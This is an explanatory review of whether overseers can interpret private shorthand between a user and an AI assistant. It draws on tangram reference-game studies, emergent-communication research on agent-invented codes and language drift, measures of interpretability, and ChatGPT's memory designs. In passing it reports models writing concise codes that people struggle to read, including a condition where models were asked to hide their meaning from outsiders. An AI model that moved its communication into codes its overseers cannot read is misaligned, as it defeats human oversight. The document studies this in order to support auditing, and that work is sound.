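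Schober and Clark attribute this to the matcher's ability to steer the conversation. If the describer mentions a duck and the matcher can't see one among the figures, the matcher can say so and the describer will try another description. They move on to the next figure once the matcher understands, even if the overhearer still doesn't.

Schober and Clark tested whether overhearers only needed more time by letting some of them stop and restart a recording as often as they liked. It didn't help, though Catchpole notes that working the cassette player might have distracted them enough to cancel out any benefit. So an overseer may not gain much from unlimited time with an old chat log.

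People who listened to the game from the beginning did better than those who started in the third round. Murfitt and McAllister (2001) found that outsiders also understood descriptions better in their original order than in reverse. In the original order, a listener hears about someone who seems to be climbing stairs before having to make sense of "stair climber". Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* and point out that outsiders did worse than the original partners but still far better than chance.

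In *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987), Clark and Schaefer found that overhearers could often identify which items a pair meant even when the pair tried to hide this from them. It is apparently hard to give a partner a usable clue without also giving it to everyone else listening.

### Strangers reading old games

Boyce and colleagues measured how much strangers understand. Their descriptions came from a large collection of online games that Boyce had run with other colleagues. Groups of two to six people played through a chat box. In each of six rounds, a describer went through the same twelve tangrams, and everyone else picked the figure they thought the describer meant.

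The researchers then recruited English speakers online as naive matchers. For each chat, which came from a single turn and included anything the original matchers had written, they chose one of the twelve figures. They learned immediately whether they were right and earned five cents for each correct choice. In the first test, 60 people each read 60 of these chats, half from the first round of a game and half from the last. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected from guessing.

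The last round was harder, but not by much, as one would expect given that each group had its own shorthand by then. Boyce and colleagues report such effects as odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. The ratio for the last round was 0.77, which would take a reader from 62% right to 56%. Its margin of error, from 0.53 to 1.10, includes 1, which would mean no effect. A second test, with another 60 readers and chats from 163 games, gave a clearer result, a ratio of 0.64, which would take the same reader from 62% to 51%.

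Catchpole found a similar decline with spoken descriptions. 72 students heard recordings from an earlier tangram game and chose among twenty figures. They identified 54% of figures from the describer's first description, 51% from the second and 42% from the eighth. The odds ratio for the eighth description compared with the first is about 0.62.

In the tests by Boyce and colleagues, outsiders' accuracy depended more on which figure was described than on which round the description came from. A reader who would identify an average figure 62% of the time would identify one that was a standard deviation easier 81% of the time, and one that was a standard deviation harder 38% of the time. The average therefore hides some figures that outsiders usually get wrong, even when the description comes from early in the game. An overseer who understood most of a log could likewise misunderstand the same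 few expressions every time.

Outsiders also found unusual wording harder to understand. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each description resembled others from the same kind of game, with a maximum score of 1. A one-point increase multiplied a reader's odds of understanding a description correctly by 12.5 in the first test and 14.8 in the second. Most descriptions differed by far less than a full point, but the link was strong, and it was stronger in the last round. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive. It fits the CHAI model, in which an outside reader falls back on ordinary usage. The length of a description had no clear effect in the first test and only a slight one in the second.

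Descriptions that worked for the original partners also tended to work for strangers, with odds ratios of 3.3 and 2.4. This qualifies the point that we can't tell from an assistant's success whether other people could read its instructions. Some descriptions in these games were poor enough to confuse everyone, so a partner's mistake was a sign that strangers might struggle too. Dana's log would contain few such mistakes if the assistant nearly always did what she wanted.

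Group size and how freely members could talk also made some difference. In the first test, strangers found late descriptions from groups of six easier to understand than those from pairs. In the second, late descriptions remained easier to understand when the original matchers could reply only with four emoji than when they could chat freely. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* (Rogers, Fay and Maybery, 2013) mentions a similar result from an earlier study, in which overhearers understood what ten-person discussions had agreed better than what five-person discussions had. Shorthand seems hardest for outsiders to read when it comes from a small group that can talk freely, and a user and a personal assistant are a group of two with few limits on how much they talk.

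### Writing for a partner and writing for oneself

Some of the describers in Catchpole's recordings had a partner who could talk back, and others got no response. By the eighth description, those with a responsive partner used an average of 6.6 words and those without one used 17.8. The outsiders, who were students, identified 47% of the figures from the short descriptions but only 32% from the long ones. If partners' agreements made sense only to the two of them, the short descriptions should have been harder for outsiders.

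Cutting the partner's voice out of the recordings made almost no difference to these late descriptions (46%), so the benefit must have come from the describer's own words. This may be because a label that one person has already understood is more likely to make sense to another. But the recordings came from only twelve describers, so a few particularly clear speakers could account for some of the gap.

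People who write for themselves don't have to make sure that a partner understands them. Rogers and colleagues report that Fussell and Krauss asked people to describe abstract shapes either for their own later use or for a stranger. The notes to self were shorter and more idiosyncratic, and strangers understood them less accurately. By this reasoning, the phrases that Dana and the assistant worked out together may be easier for outsiders to understand than notes either of them wrote for private use.

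A live conversation can also start almost as tersely as a private note. In their own experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that people typing to a partner in the same room opened with descriptions about as long as those other people wrote for themselves. They could be this brief because the partner could ask for more. So even the first mention of something in a log may be cryptic, and the explanation may come several messages later.

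The people who use the shorthand are poor judges of how clear it is. In the experiments behind *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers said ambiguous sentences and tried to convey one particular meaning. They consistently overestimated how often their listeners understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically make this mistake. A user who wants to know whether a stranger could follow her messages might do better to explain them to a colleague and ask the colleague to judge.

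### What the history is worth to a reader

In the earlier tests, strangers read isolated turns from many different games. For a third experiment, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games in which shorthand had clearly formed. In these games, descriptions had become much shorter, the original players had understood them well, and the labels were unusual. The researchers had 196 people each read all 72 turns of one game, about half in the original order and the rest in a random order.

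Reading the turns in order rather than shuffled multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24, and playing in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.35. Someone who would get half the figures right with the turns shuffled would get about 69% right with the turns in order and 91% as a player.

The benefit of order shrank somewhat in later rounds, while the benefit of taking part did not. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the original players may have tried harder, but Schober and Clark's explanation would also predict the larger benefit of taking part, since only the players could question the describer. An overseer with a complete log, assuming privacy rules allow access to one, gets the benefit of order but not that of taking part.

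The odds ratio of 2.24 probably understates how much a log helps readers, because it compares readers who had the turns in order with readers who had them shuffled, rather than with readers who had no log. Readers with shuffled turns still had the entire game, and as they worked through it they could learn that the players called one of the figures "the chicken".

A log is also more reliable than a listener's memory. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled 60 conversations after a brief delay. Overhearers remembered less than the people who took part, and were worse at remembering who said what. With shorthand, it can matter a lot whether the user or the assistant introduced a phrase.

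Even a complete record of a pair's talk may be of little use to someone who can't see the things being discussed. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark timed the first round that describers played with each kind of new matcher. The round took 70 seconds with matchers who had sat beside the describer during the earlier game, 128 seconds with those who had watched it on a monitor, and 196 seconds with newcomers. With matchers who had heard all six rounds of the earlier game but seen no figures, it took 217 seconds, which was not reliably different from the time with newcomers.

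These times depend on the describer as well as the matcher, and describers gave the longest explanations to the people who had seen no figures. So some of those listeners may have understood more than the describers assumed. Still, six rounds of listening saved no measurable time.

### Language models as readers

An overseer might use a program instead of a person to read the logs. Boyce and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Given each description without any history, CLIP picked the right tangram 31% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network to correct CLIP's biases, such as favoring certain images regardless of the text, and accuracy rose to 55% on descriptions the network hadn't seen. Some of the descriptions that were difficult for people were also difficult for the combined system, but the correlation was modest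 (0.33).

In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave the ten games with strong shorthand to four openly available models that handle images and text: Qwen 2.5 VL, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Kimi VL. They varied what each model could read before interpreting a description, and measured accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the right figure.

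With no history, the models did only slightly better than chance. With the earlier turns of the same game, they improved rapidly and reached about 80% accuracy, except for Qwen, which got much worse in later rounds, possibly because the text had become too long for it. With turns from other games, they reached only 30% to 50%, so practice at the task explains just part of the improvement, and the models also needed the history of the particular group whose words they were reading.

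They also needed the part of that history about the figure in question. When the researchers removed every earlier turn about that figure but kept the rest of the game, accuracy was again low. Knowing what a group called the other eleven figures helped little. If the March exchange about "gentle" were missing from Dana's log, a model probably couldn't work out its meaning from her other shorthand.

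The comparison with people is uneven, because the models were shown the correct answer to every earlier turn, while people learned only whether their own choice was right. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and a current one might well do better even without the history. Models and people also had trouble with different descriptions, which may be the more lasting finding. When both read the games in order, the correlation between a model's accuracy on each description and people's was between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human readers. A model's ability to follow a log is therefore weak evidence that a person could.

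### Reading without a list of answers

All these readers had the possible answers in front of them. Someone who reads "chicken" next to twelve figures only has to pick the one that looks most like a chicken. An overseer who reads "the Tuesday thing" has to work out what it refers to without a list of possible answers.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a description always fits the item it is meant for and has a 10% chance of fitting each of the others, and the reader picks at random among the items that fit. With N possible items, the chance of picking the right one is

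(1 − 0.9ᴺ) / (0.1 · N)

| Possible items | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 86% |
| 12 | 60% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The 10% is an assumption that puts the twelve-item case close to the 62% that Boyce and colleagues found. With twenty items the formula gives 44%, which is within the range of Catchpole's results, although the two experiments differed in other ways. The clue in the description is equally good in every row, so a reader who does well with twelve pictures could still do very badly with a thousand possible meanings.

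Real logs may be easier for outsiders to read than these experiments suggest. Dana's assistant may have only thirty or so recurring jobs, and anyone who knew what they were could choose from a list, though a longer one than in the experiments. By the same formula, they would have a 32% chance of picking the right job, even without using the surrounding messages or the fact that it was a Tuesday. Tangrams are also unusually hard to talk about because, unlike invoices and reminders, they have no ordinary names. And the readers in these experiments were strangers earning a few cents per answer, while an auditor could spend an afternoon on one phrase.

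Other differences make real shorthand harder for outsiders to understand. The experimental labels developed over six or eight rounds in a single session, whereas Dana's have had months to drift. Most tangram labels also describe the figure, so even when shortened they keep some resemblance to it, unlike "the Tuesday thing".

The scoring is also generous, because a reader who picks the right figure gets full credit even if the describer was thinking of a different part of it. Dana's business partner could correctly choose "send softer reminders" from a list of twelve instructions and still not know that two clients should get no letter at all. To test for this, the list would have to include near misses, such as an instruction to drop the late fee but send everyone a letter.

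Outsiders can probably get the gist of most shorthand when they know roughly what it could be about. The experiments give much less reason to expect that they would recover an exact instruction from a log, and overseers often need the exact instruction.

If an overseer uses the log of the assistant's actions to interpret Dana's message, they can't then use that interpretation to check whether the assistant did what she asked. If four reminders went out a minute after her message, the overseer can probably tell what "the Tuesday thing" meant. But if the assistant had misunderstood "gentle" and written to all six clients, the overseer would conclude in the same way that Dana had asked for six letters.

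## Codes invented by trained agents and tests of whether people can read them

Researchers in *emergent communication* study the codes that agents develop from scratch while learning a task together. Unlike Dana's shorthand, which began as English, these codes have no ordinary word meanings for an outsider to start from. The researchers have devised several ways to measure whether people could understand them. Some of these measures would also help an overseer dealing with a user's shorthand, though each can mislead.

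### How joint training produces a code

Suppose a sender network is shown object A or B and transmits symbol 1 or 2, and a receiver network has to guess the object. At first both act at random. Eventually, by chance, the sender transmits 2 for A and the receiver guesses A. Training makes both choices more likely each time this happens, until 2 reliably means A. If the early successes had paired 1 with A, the networks would have settled on the opposite code. With n objects and n symbols, n! codes work perfectly, which is 24 for four objects and over 3.6 million for ten.

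A common training method, REINFORCE, changes each network's weights after a game by an amount proportional to

R · ∇ log π(m | s)

Here π(m | s) is the probability that the network chooses message m in situation s, ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and R is the reward. A success makes the message more likely and a failure makes it less likely, whether or not a person could understand the message. In *joint training*, researchers adjust both networks at once, usually with the same reward.

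Even so, by 2017 several groups had reported that agents trained this way developed languages people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested when this happens. Their game had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent saw the object. The other had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each question and each answer was a single symbol. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

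When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. For example, both 14-31 and 40-1 meant a red filled triangle. The agents got both attributes right for every object they had trained with, but for only 25.6% of new objects, which had no assigned pairs.

The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough to give each attribute and each value its own symbol. The asking agent instead named both attributes with its first symbol, and the answering agent used its two symbols together to pick out one of the sixteen possible combinations. The same symbol meant different things in the first and second answers, and the code remained very hard to interpret.

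Single symbols got stable meanings only after a further restriction. The researchers left the answering agent four symbols and erased its memory between questions, so it couldn't tell the first question from the second. The questioning agent then used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and 1 meant "triangle" in reply to Y and "blue" in reply to X. The agents got 74.4% of the new objects right. A person with a short table of these meanings could follow any exchange, but without the table nobody could guess that 1 means "blue". In all three versions the agents were equally successful on the objects from training.

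*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why agents can succeed with a code that doesn't group similar things together. Suppose the sender has only two messages for the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11. One code uses the first message for 0 and 1 and the second for 10 and 11, while another pairs 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. If the receiver has to choose between the right number and one drawn at random from the four, both codes succeed 75% of the time, because the random number fits the message half the time. But if the receiver has to name a number as close as possible to the right one, the average squared error is 0.25 with the first code and 25.25 with the second.

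Ben Zion and colleagues call a code *semantically consistent* if things that share a message are, on average, more alike than things in general:

E[Var(X | m)] < Var(X)

The variance of the four numbers is 25.25, so the second code fails the test. The researchers prove that an optimal solution can fail the test when the game is to pick the target from a set of candidates, but that every optimal solution passes, under mild assumptions, when the game is to reconstruct the target. Reference games involve picking, so two agents can play them optimally with messages whose uses share nothing a person could learn.

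### Language drift

Agents that start with a readable code may not keep it readable, because later joint training can change what the symbols mean, a problem researchers call *language drift*. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to convey a concept to a student network using pictures. To convey "red", a person might choose a large red square and a small red circle, which have only their colour in common. Teachers trained jointly with their students never chose such pairs, compared with 36% of the time for random choice and 87% for teachers that learned to teach a student already trained on ordinary examples.

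Milli and colleagues also trained the student on ordinary examples first, then trained it and the teacher together. The resulting codes were no easier to interpret than those of pairs trained together from the start, so the initial training seems to have made no lasting difference. They report this in a footnote without numbers, and the networks were small, so we can't infer from it how fast a language model trained on a large amount of English would drift.

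### Topographic similarity

If a code has some system to it, similar things should get similar messages. *Topographic similarity* measures this. For every pair of objects, the researcher works out how far apart the objects are and how far apart their messages are, and then calculates the rank correlation ρ between the two lists of distances:

ρ = corr( rank d(xᵢ, xⱼ), rank d(mᵢ, mⱼ) )

The distance between two objects can be the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages can be the number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. A score of 1 means the two lists of distances have the same order.

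Here are two codes for four cards:

| Card | Swapped code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | red square | blue circle |
| Blue square | red circle | blue square |
| Red circle | blue square | circle red |
| Red square | blue circle | red square |
| **Topographic similarity** | **1** | **0.5** |
| **Cards an English speaker gets right** | **0 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

In the swapped code, two messages differ in as many words as their cards differ in attributes, so the score is perfect, yet an English speaker would get every card wrong. In the free-order code, turning "blue circle" into "circle red" takes two changes although the cards differ only in colour. Such mismatches halve the score, but anyone can understand the messages.

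The measure compares messages only with each other, not with how people normally use the words. A high score suggests that someone with a glossary could learn the code quickly, but a stranger may still be unable to read it. Synonyms can produce a low score, since the same picture can have several good captions.

Agents can also succeed at their task with almost no topographic similarity in their messages. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) trained agents on photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas. The receivers picked the right photograph about 95% of the time, while topographic similarity stayed close to zero.

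### Probing classifiers

A *probing classifier*, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact about the situation from the agents' messages. If it does better on new messages than a classifier that ignores them, the messages contain information about that fact. With the swapped code above, a probe trained on labelled examples would soon identify the colour every time, since "red" always goes with blue cards. This wouldn't help a reader who had no labelled examples.

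In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026), two agents had to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid and could send one of four symbols at each step. Pairs that developed their own code needed 28.7 steps on average, compared with 43.2 for pairs with a fixed code that gave the treasure's direction. A probe identified an agent's situation from the invented symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

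The code looks useful and partly readable, but the figures may be unreliable. If some situations came up much more often than others, a classifier could beat 25% without using the symbols. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for a set of four symbols, but the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits.

### Whether anyone acts on a message

A message can match what its sender does and still have no effect on other agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two properties. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and *positive listening* if another agent's messages change its behaviour.

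One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's messages m and its own later actions a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

If an agent goes left and right equally often and always sends 1 before left and 2 before right, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages have nothing to do with its actions, the value is 0.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent's payoff depended on what both did. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting. In the smallest games, speaker consistency reached 0.202, which suggested that the agents were announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The messages could no longer help their recipients, but speaker consistency was still 0.198.

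This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two became related by accident. When the researchers gave the agents separate networks for acting and signalling, the value fell to 0.028. Similarly, Dana's assistant might write "gentle" in its notes every time it leaves out the late fee, but never use the note to decide what to send.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication*. They hold the situation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and record how the recipient's choice of action changes. In each situation the influence is

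Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

and they average it over many games. An overseer with access to Dana's assistant could do something similar by running it again on the same client list with "gentle" changed to "as usual". If it sends the same emails either way, the word has no influence. If the two wordings are equally likely and each always leads to its own set of emails, the influence is log 2 again.

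Keeping the situation the same matters because a message might make the recipient go left in half of all situations and right in the other half, and the average would then show no effect.

In the games with changing payoffs, the messages had almost no influence. Lowe and colleagues report this influence on a scale whose minimum is the logarithm of the number of available messages, or 1.386 for the four messages in the smallest games. The average there was 1.408, and in 89% of games the value was within 2% of the minimum. Probes could predict what the partner would do almost as accurately without its message, because the payoffs already revealed it, which may be why the agents didn't listen.

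Causal influence comes closest of these measures to what an auditor needs, because it tests whether a message changed what an agent did. But it doesn't reveal what the message means. The version that Lowe and colleagues use also covers only the next action, so it would miss an instruction that takes effect a week later. And it requires a working copy of the agent, because an overseer who has only old logs can't change a word and see how the agent would have responded.

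### Automatic rule extraction

ASRD, the method that Vanderplaetse and colleagues propose, looks for the meanings of particular symbols. It works in four steps:

1. Group the messages by some property of the images, such as the shapes in them.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, treat their symbols as one combination.
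4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since they don't distinguish anything.

The researchers applied it to agents that described drawings of two shapes, with one shape beside, above or diagonal to the other. The messages were ten symbols long, but for one version of the agents seven positions never changed. Some of the rules for the remaining three positions were:

| Shapes in the drawing | Pattern |
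|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12, any, any |
| Two filled squares | any, any, 10 |
| Two filled circles | any, 10, 10 |
| A filled square and a filled circle | 10, 10, 10 |

No rule covered the shapes' relative positions. The agents apparently hadn't learned to communicate these, which fits their low success rate of about 24%. Such a gap would be hard to discover by reading a few messages.

The rules give the message for each drawing, but a reader has to work out the drawing from the message, and 10-10-10 fits three of the four rows. ASRD also finds only the properties that someone has thought to list. If an analyst grouped Dana's messages by whether the emails mentioned a late fee, the method might connect "gentle" with leaving the fee out, but it would miss the clients who need more time unless the analyst had recorded who they were. It can also find little when each message stands for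 one thing as a whole, as with the photographs, where one long string of symbols corresponded just to "skateboarding".

### Translation into words or pictures

One way to translate a code into ordinary language is to collect all the situations in which the agents use a symbol and describe what those situations have in common. Suppose that when a self-driving car sends the symbol 7, it is at position 3 on a road 60% of the time and at position 8 the rest of the time. Translating 7 as "I am at position 3" would be clear but wrong 40% of the time. "I am probably at position 3 but may be at position 8" is clumsier but more accurate.

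Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, dealt with this uncertainty by translating the agents' symbols into a picture instead of a sentence. Participants drove a simulated car through a junction where none of the cars could see the others. The other cars were trained agents that sent each other symbols. A program turned these symbols into warning triangles on a map to show how likely each position was to contain a car.

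The researchers analysed data from 126 people, who got through safely in about 80% of trials when the agents sent messages only part of the time and in 75% when they sent them constantly. People could evidently work with the translated messages and did slightly better with fewer of them. However, every participant had the map, so the experiment doesn't show how much the translation itself helped. It also doesn't test translations that leave something out, such as the clients whom "gentle" exempts, but read well enough that an overseer would have no reason to doubt them.

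### Tests with people

The most direct test is to give people the messages and see what they do with them, as the studies of naive matchers did with human shorthand. In another experiment, Karten and colleagues had 76 people play both roles in a search game with a trained agent. A "child" on a grid could send one symbol to a "parent", who had to find the child within twenty steps. Nobody explained the symbols, so people had to learn them over twenty trials in each role.

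Half of the participants used a code in which symbols close together in the agents' internal representation tended to refer to nearby places. The other half used a code without this structure. When people played the child and chose the symbols, the search took 13.1 steps with the structured code and 14.5 with the other. There was no reliable difference between the codes when people played the parent and read the agent's symbols.

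Karten and colleagues suggest that people who get a misleading message keep exploring anyway, which would hide some of the benefit. Even so, the result matters for overseers, who mostly read messages rather than send them. The code had the kind of regularity that scores high on topographic similarity, but it gave readers no measurable advantage.

People can also misread examples that look sensible to a designer. In one test by Milli and colleagues, the teacher had to convey a category of lines with two typical lengths, and it learned to show one line of each. That choice is obvious to someone who knows there are two, but many of the people who saw the lines seem to have assumed a single typical length somewhere in between. People who saw these lines got the category entirely right only 18% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw random examples.

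### Languages shaped by people and models together

In the studies described so far, agents trained with each other and people saw the code only once it was finished. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), people and a language model instead changed a code as they used it. The code began as arbitrary labels, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Each player learned fifteen labels and then played four rounds of a reference game with four pictures to choose from. Players could name the pictures however they liked. The study used 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of copies of Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, and 15 pairs of one person and one copy of the model.

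Learning the vocabulary was much harder for people. Before the game, they picked the right label about half the time, while the model, which had the whole vocabulary in its input, was right 97% of the time. Human pairs still improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the last. Mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but finished below both human pairs and model pairs. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs thought their partner was human.

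After the game, 84% of the labels from human pairs were distinct, compared with 62% from model pairs. The models more often used one label for several pictures, which works as long as only one of those pictures is among the four choices. An outside reader who didn't know the choices would have trouble telling which picture a label meant. The models' labels were also longer. In mixed pairs, the length and variety of labels were closer to those of human pairs, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model.

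They connect this with the drift that can occur when developers train models on text written by other models. They think such text gradually comes to suit models rather than people, and that regular contact with people would counteract this. The mixed pairs' results fit that idea, but the model's weights didn't change during the game, so the experiment didn't test training.

Topographic similarity would have given a different impression, because it was lower for the mixed pairs than for the model pairs. People varied the order of the parts and used more than one form for the same thing, and the measure penalizes both. "Human-like" here means only that the labels were statistically similar to those of human pairs. Nobody outside a pair tried to read its labels. One human pair wrote "pufepufe" for two green shapes. A stranger might guess from the repetition that there were two of something,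 but would be unlikely to guess that they were green.

### Concise codes that models write on request

A language model can also make up a code all at once. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and three other models from 2024 and 2025 in reference games with ten images. The images were flags, photographs or computer-generated arrangements of simple solids.

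A tight word limit alone was enough to make GPT-4o invent words. When it had to describe an image in a single word, it made one up for 14% of the photographs and 64% of the arrangements of solids. When it was allowed two words, it almost never did. The meanings of some invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to guess, but the meaning of "Zylo" is not.

The researchers then asked the models to invent a concise code. The sender wrote a small dictionary, with about ten entries on average for GPT-4o, and used it to describe the target. With flag descriptions of about ten characters, a GPT-4o receiver that had the dictionary picked the right image 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary English of the same length. The code also did better than English for photographs, but not for the solids.

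Receivers that didn't know the sender was using a code did markedly worse. Their accuracy was lower by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and by 30 to 40 for the solids. To see how people would manage, Carmeli and colleagues showed 15 of them GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags without explaining the code:

| Reader | Ordinary English, up to five words | Concise code, one word |
|---|---|---|
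| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Best of the other models | 93% | 48% |
| People | 85% | 43% |

Some of the decline comes from having one word instead of five, so the table overstates how much harder the code itself was to read. GPT-4o was also the best reader of plain English, but its lead over the next model grew from 4 points in English to 23 on the code, which suggests that a model has an advantage in reading codes written by a copy of itself. If so, an overseer who used the assistant's own model to check whether a message was clear would overestimate how well a person could follow it. In another condition, the researchers asked the models to hide their meaning from outsiders, and both people and models understood less.

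The sender writes down its definitions in English, which gives readers an advantage they didn't have with the agents that Kottur and colleagues trained. Looking up one word may still not be enough, because a definition can use other invented words. GPT-4o, for example, defined "snarp" as a "zorp" next to a "plok", and it defined those words in the same dictionary as a matte cylinder and a small cube. The models also wrote each dictionary for a particular set of ten images, so an overseer who found "snarp" in a log would have to know which dictionary the sender was using.

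## Where an assistant stores a user's shorthand and what can be read there

Researchers asked GPT-4o to write its dictionaries, but nobody asked Dana's assistant to define "gentle", so a written definition exists only if the product saved one. Depending on its design, the assistant might find the word's history in the open chat, a saved note, an automatic summary or an archive of old chats. If a developer trained an adapter on Dana's conversations, the adapter's weights could also hold the meaning.

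### The open chat and the saved note

While a chat is open, the product sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. So in March, Dana could scroll up and read the same exchange the model was using, and an overseer with the log could read it too. In a new chat, the model depends on a memory store.

OpenAI has described three successive designs for ChatGPT's memory. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced the first, called saved memories, as a test that February. ChatGPT saved details that a user asked it to remember or that it picked up itself, and carried them into later chats. Users could read and delete these entries in their settings.

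OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about the company's June 2026 redesign, explains that the first system wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". If Dana had typed "remember that gentle means no late fee, and skip anyone who has asked for more time", the entry would have come close to defining her shorthand. But she had no reason to type that in March, because the assistant already understood her.

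An entry can also omit the circumstances behind it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that its writer once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered that the writer doesn't care for them. That may be true, but people also leave out an ingredient because a guest dislikes it. Similarly, an assistant could store a request to drop one client's late fee as a rule for all clients.

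The 2024 post adds that memories aren't linked to particular conversations, and that deleting a chat doesn't delete its memories. An overseer might therefore find a definition of "gentle" but not the exchange it came from. Ueno's design for recording the origin of shared symbols would fill this gap. Some ChatGPT plans now keep a version history of saved memories, which would at least show whether the wording had changed.

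### Summaries written in the background

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats that users had never asked it to remember. A background process, which the company calls "dreaming", reviews many conversations and compiles what could be useful later. Dana would no longer have to say "remember", but she would have less control over what the system kept.

The software developer Simon Willison discovered by accident that ChatGPT was using details from his earlier chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photograph of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, which he hadn't mentioned in the request. He also had to repeat an experiment on guessing where a photograph was taken, because ChatGPT already had the town's name from earlier chats.

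Users could browse their saved memories, but they had no similar page for this new material. Willison got ChatGPT to print it with a prompt that asked for the text under four specific headings. The output was a long profile covering programming interests, cooking, pelicans and average message length. This is good evidence that the model received a detailed summary, though a model can get some wording wrong when it repeats its input.

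The June 2026 redesign made dreaming the main memory system and added a page that summarizes what it has compiled. Users can correct this summary, add to it, or tell ChatGPT when to bring up a topic. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that in OpenAI's tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 design to 82.8% with the 2026 design, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

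One of OpenAI's examples is close to private shorthand. A user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and ChatGPT correctly fills in the camera, the housing and two kinds of flash from earlier chats. But anyone can tell from the phrase what kind of thing it refers to, and the user would notice a mistake because the answer lists the equipment. "The Tuesday thing" gives the system much less information, and Dana might not notice a mistake until a client complained.

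By late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* described two versions of memory. The "improved" version continually updates a broad summary, while the older one keeps a list of separate entries. Some users can switch between them in settings.

### Why a summary can lose a definition

Suppose the background process reads Dana's chats and writes that she runs a design studio, chases late invoices every week and prefers a polite tone with clients. All of this is true and would help with most of her requests. But a model with only this summary would probably write six polite letters, including two to clients who should get none, and might mention the late fee in all of them.

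A summary has to be much shorter than the chats it covers, so it makes sense to keep facts that are likely to help in many conversations. The definition of "gentle" helps only when Dana uses the word, though it then matters more than anything else in the summary. A process that selects details by how often they come up could easily drop it.

"Gentle" also doesn't seem to need a definition, whereas a program might flag "snarp" as unfamiliar and save an explanation. Automatic summaries may therefore be most likely to lose shorthand that gives a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, which is the kind that outsiders misread with confidence.

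The material that the system carries forward may not include the explanation. In a later post, Willison noted that ChatGPT's memory left out the model's own replies, though the design has since changed. If the assistant had spelled out the milder reminders in March and Dana had answered "yes, do that", a record of only her messages would contain her agreement but not what she agreed to.

Repeated rewriting can cause further losses. If a program writes each day's summary from the previous day's, a detail with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has a 22% chance of surviving 150 of them. OpenAI's process can also use the original chats, which should reduce this loss.

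Some rewriting is deliberate. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This keeps the assistant up to date, but an overseer who reads Dana's summary in August may not see the text the model received in May.

### What the summary page leaves out

The model may have a definition of "gentle" that the summary page doesn't show. OpenAI calls the page a high-level view and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also use past chats, uploaded files and connected email, so it might read the March exchange itself even though the summary never mentions it.

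Conversely, a definition that appears on the page may not have influenced how the assistant handled a particular request, because ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each answer. An overseer needs to know what the model received with that request, and neither the page nor the archive of chats records that.

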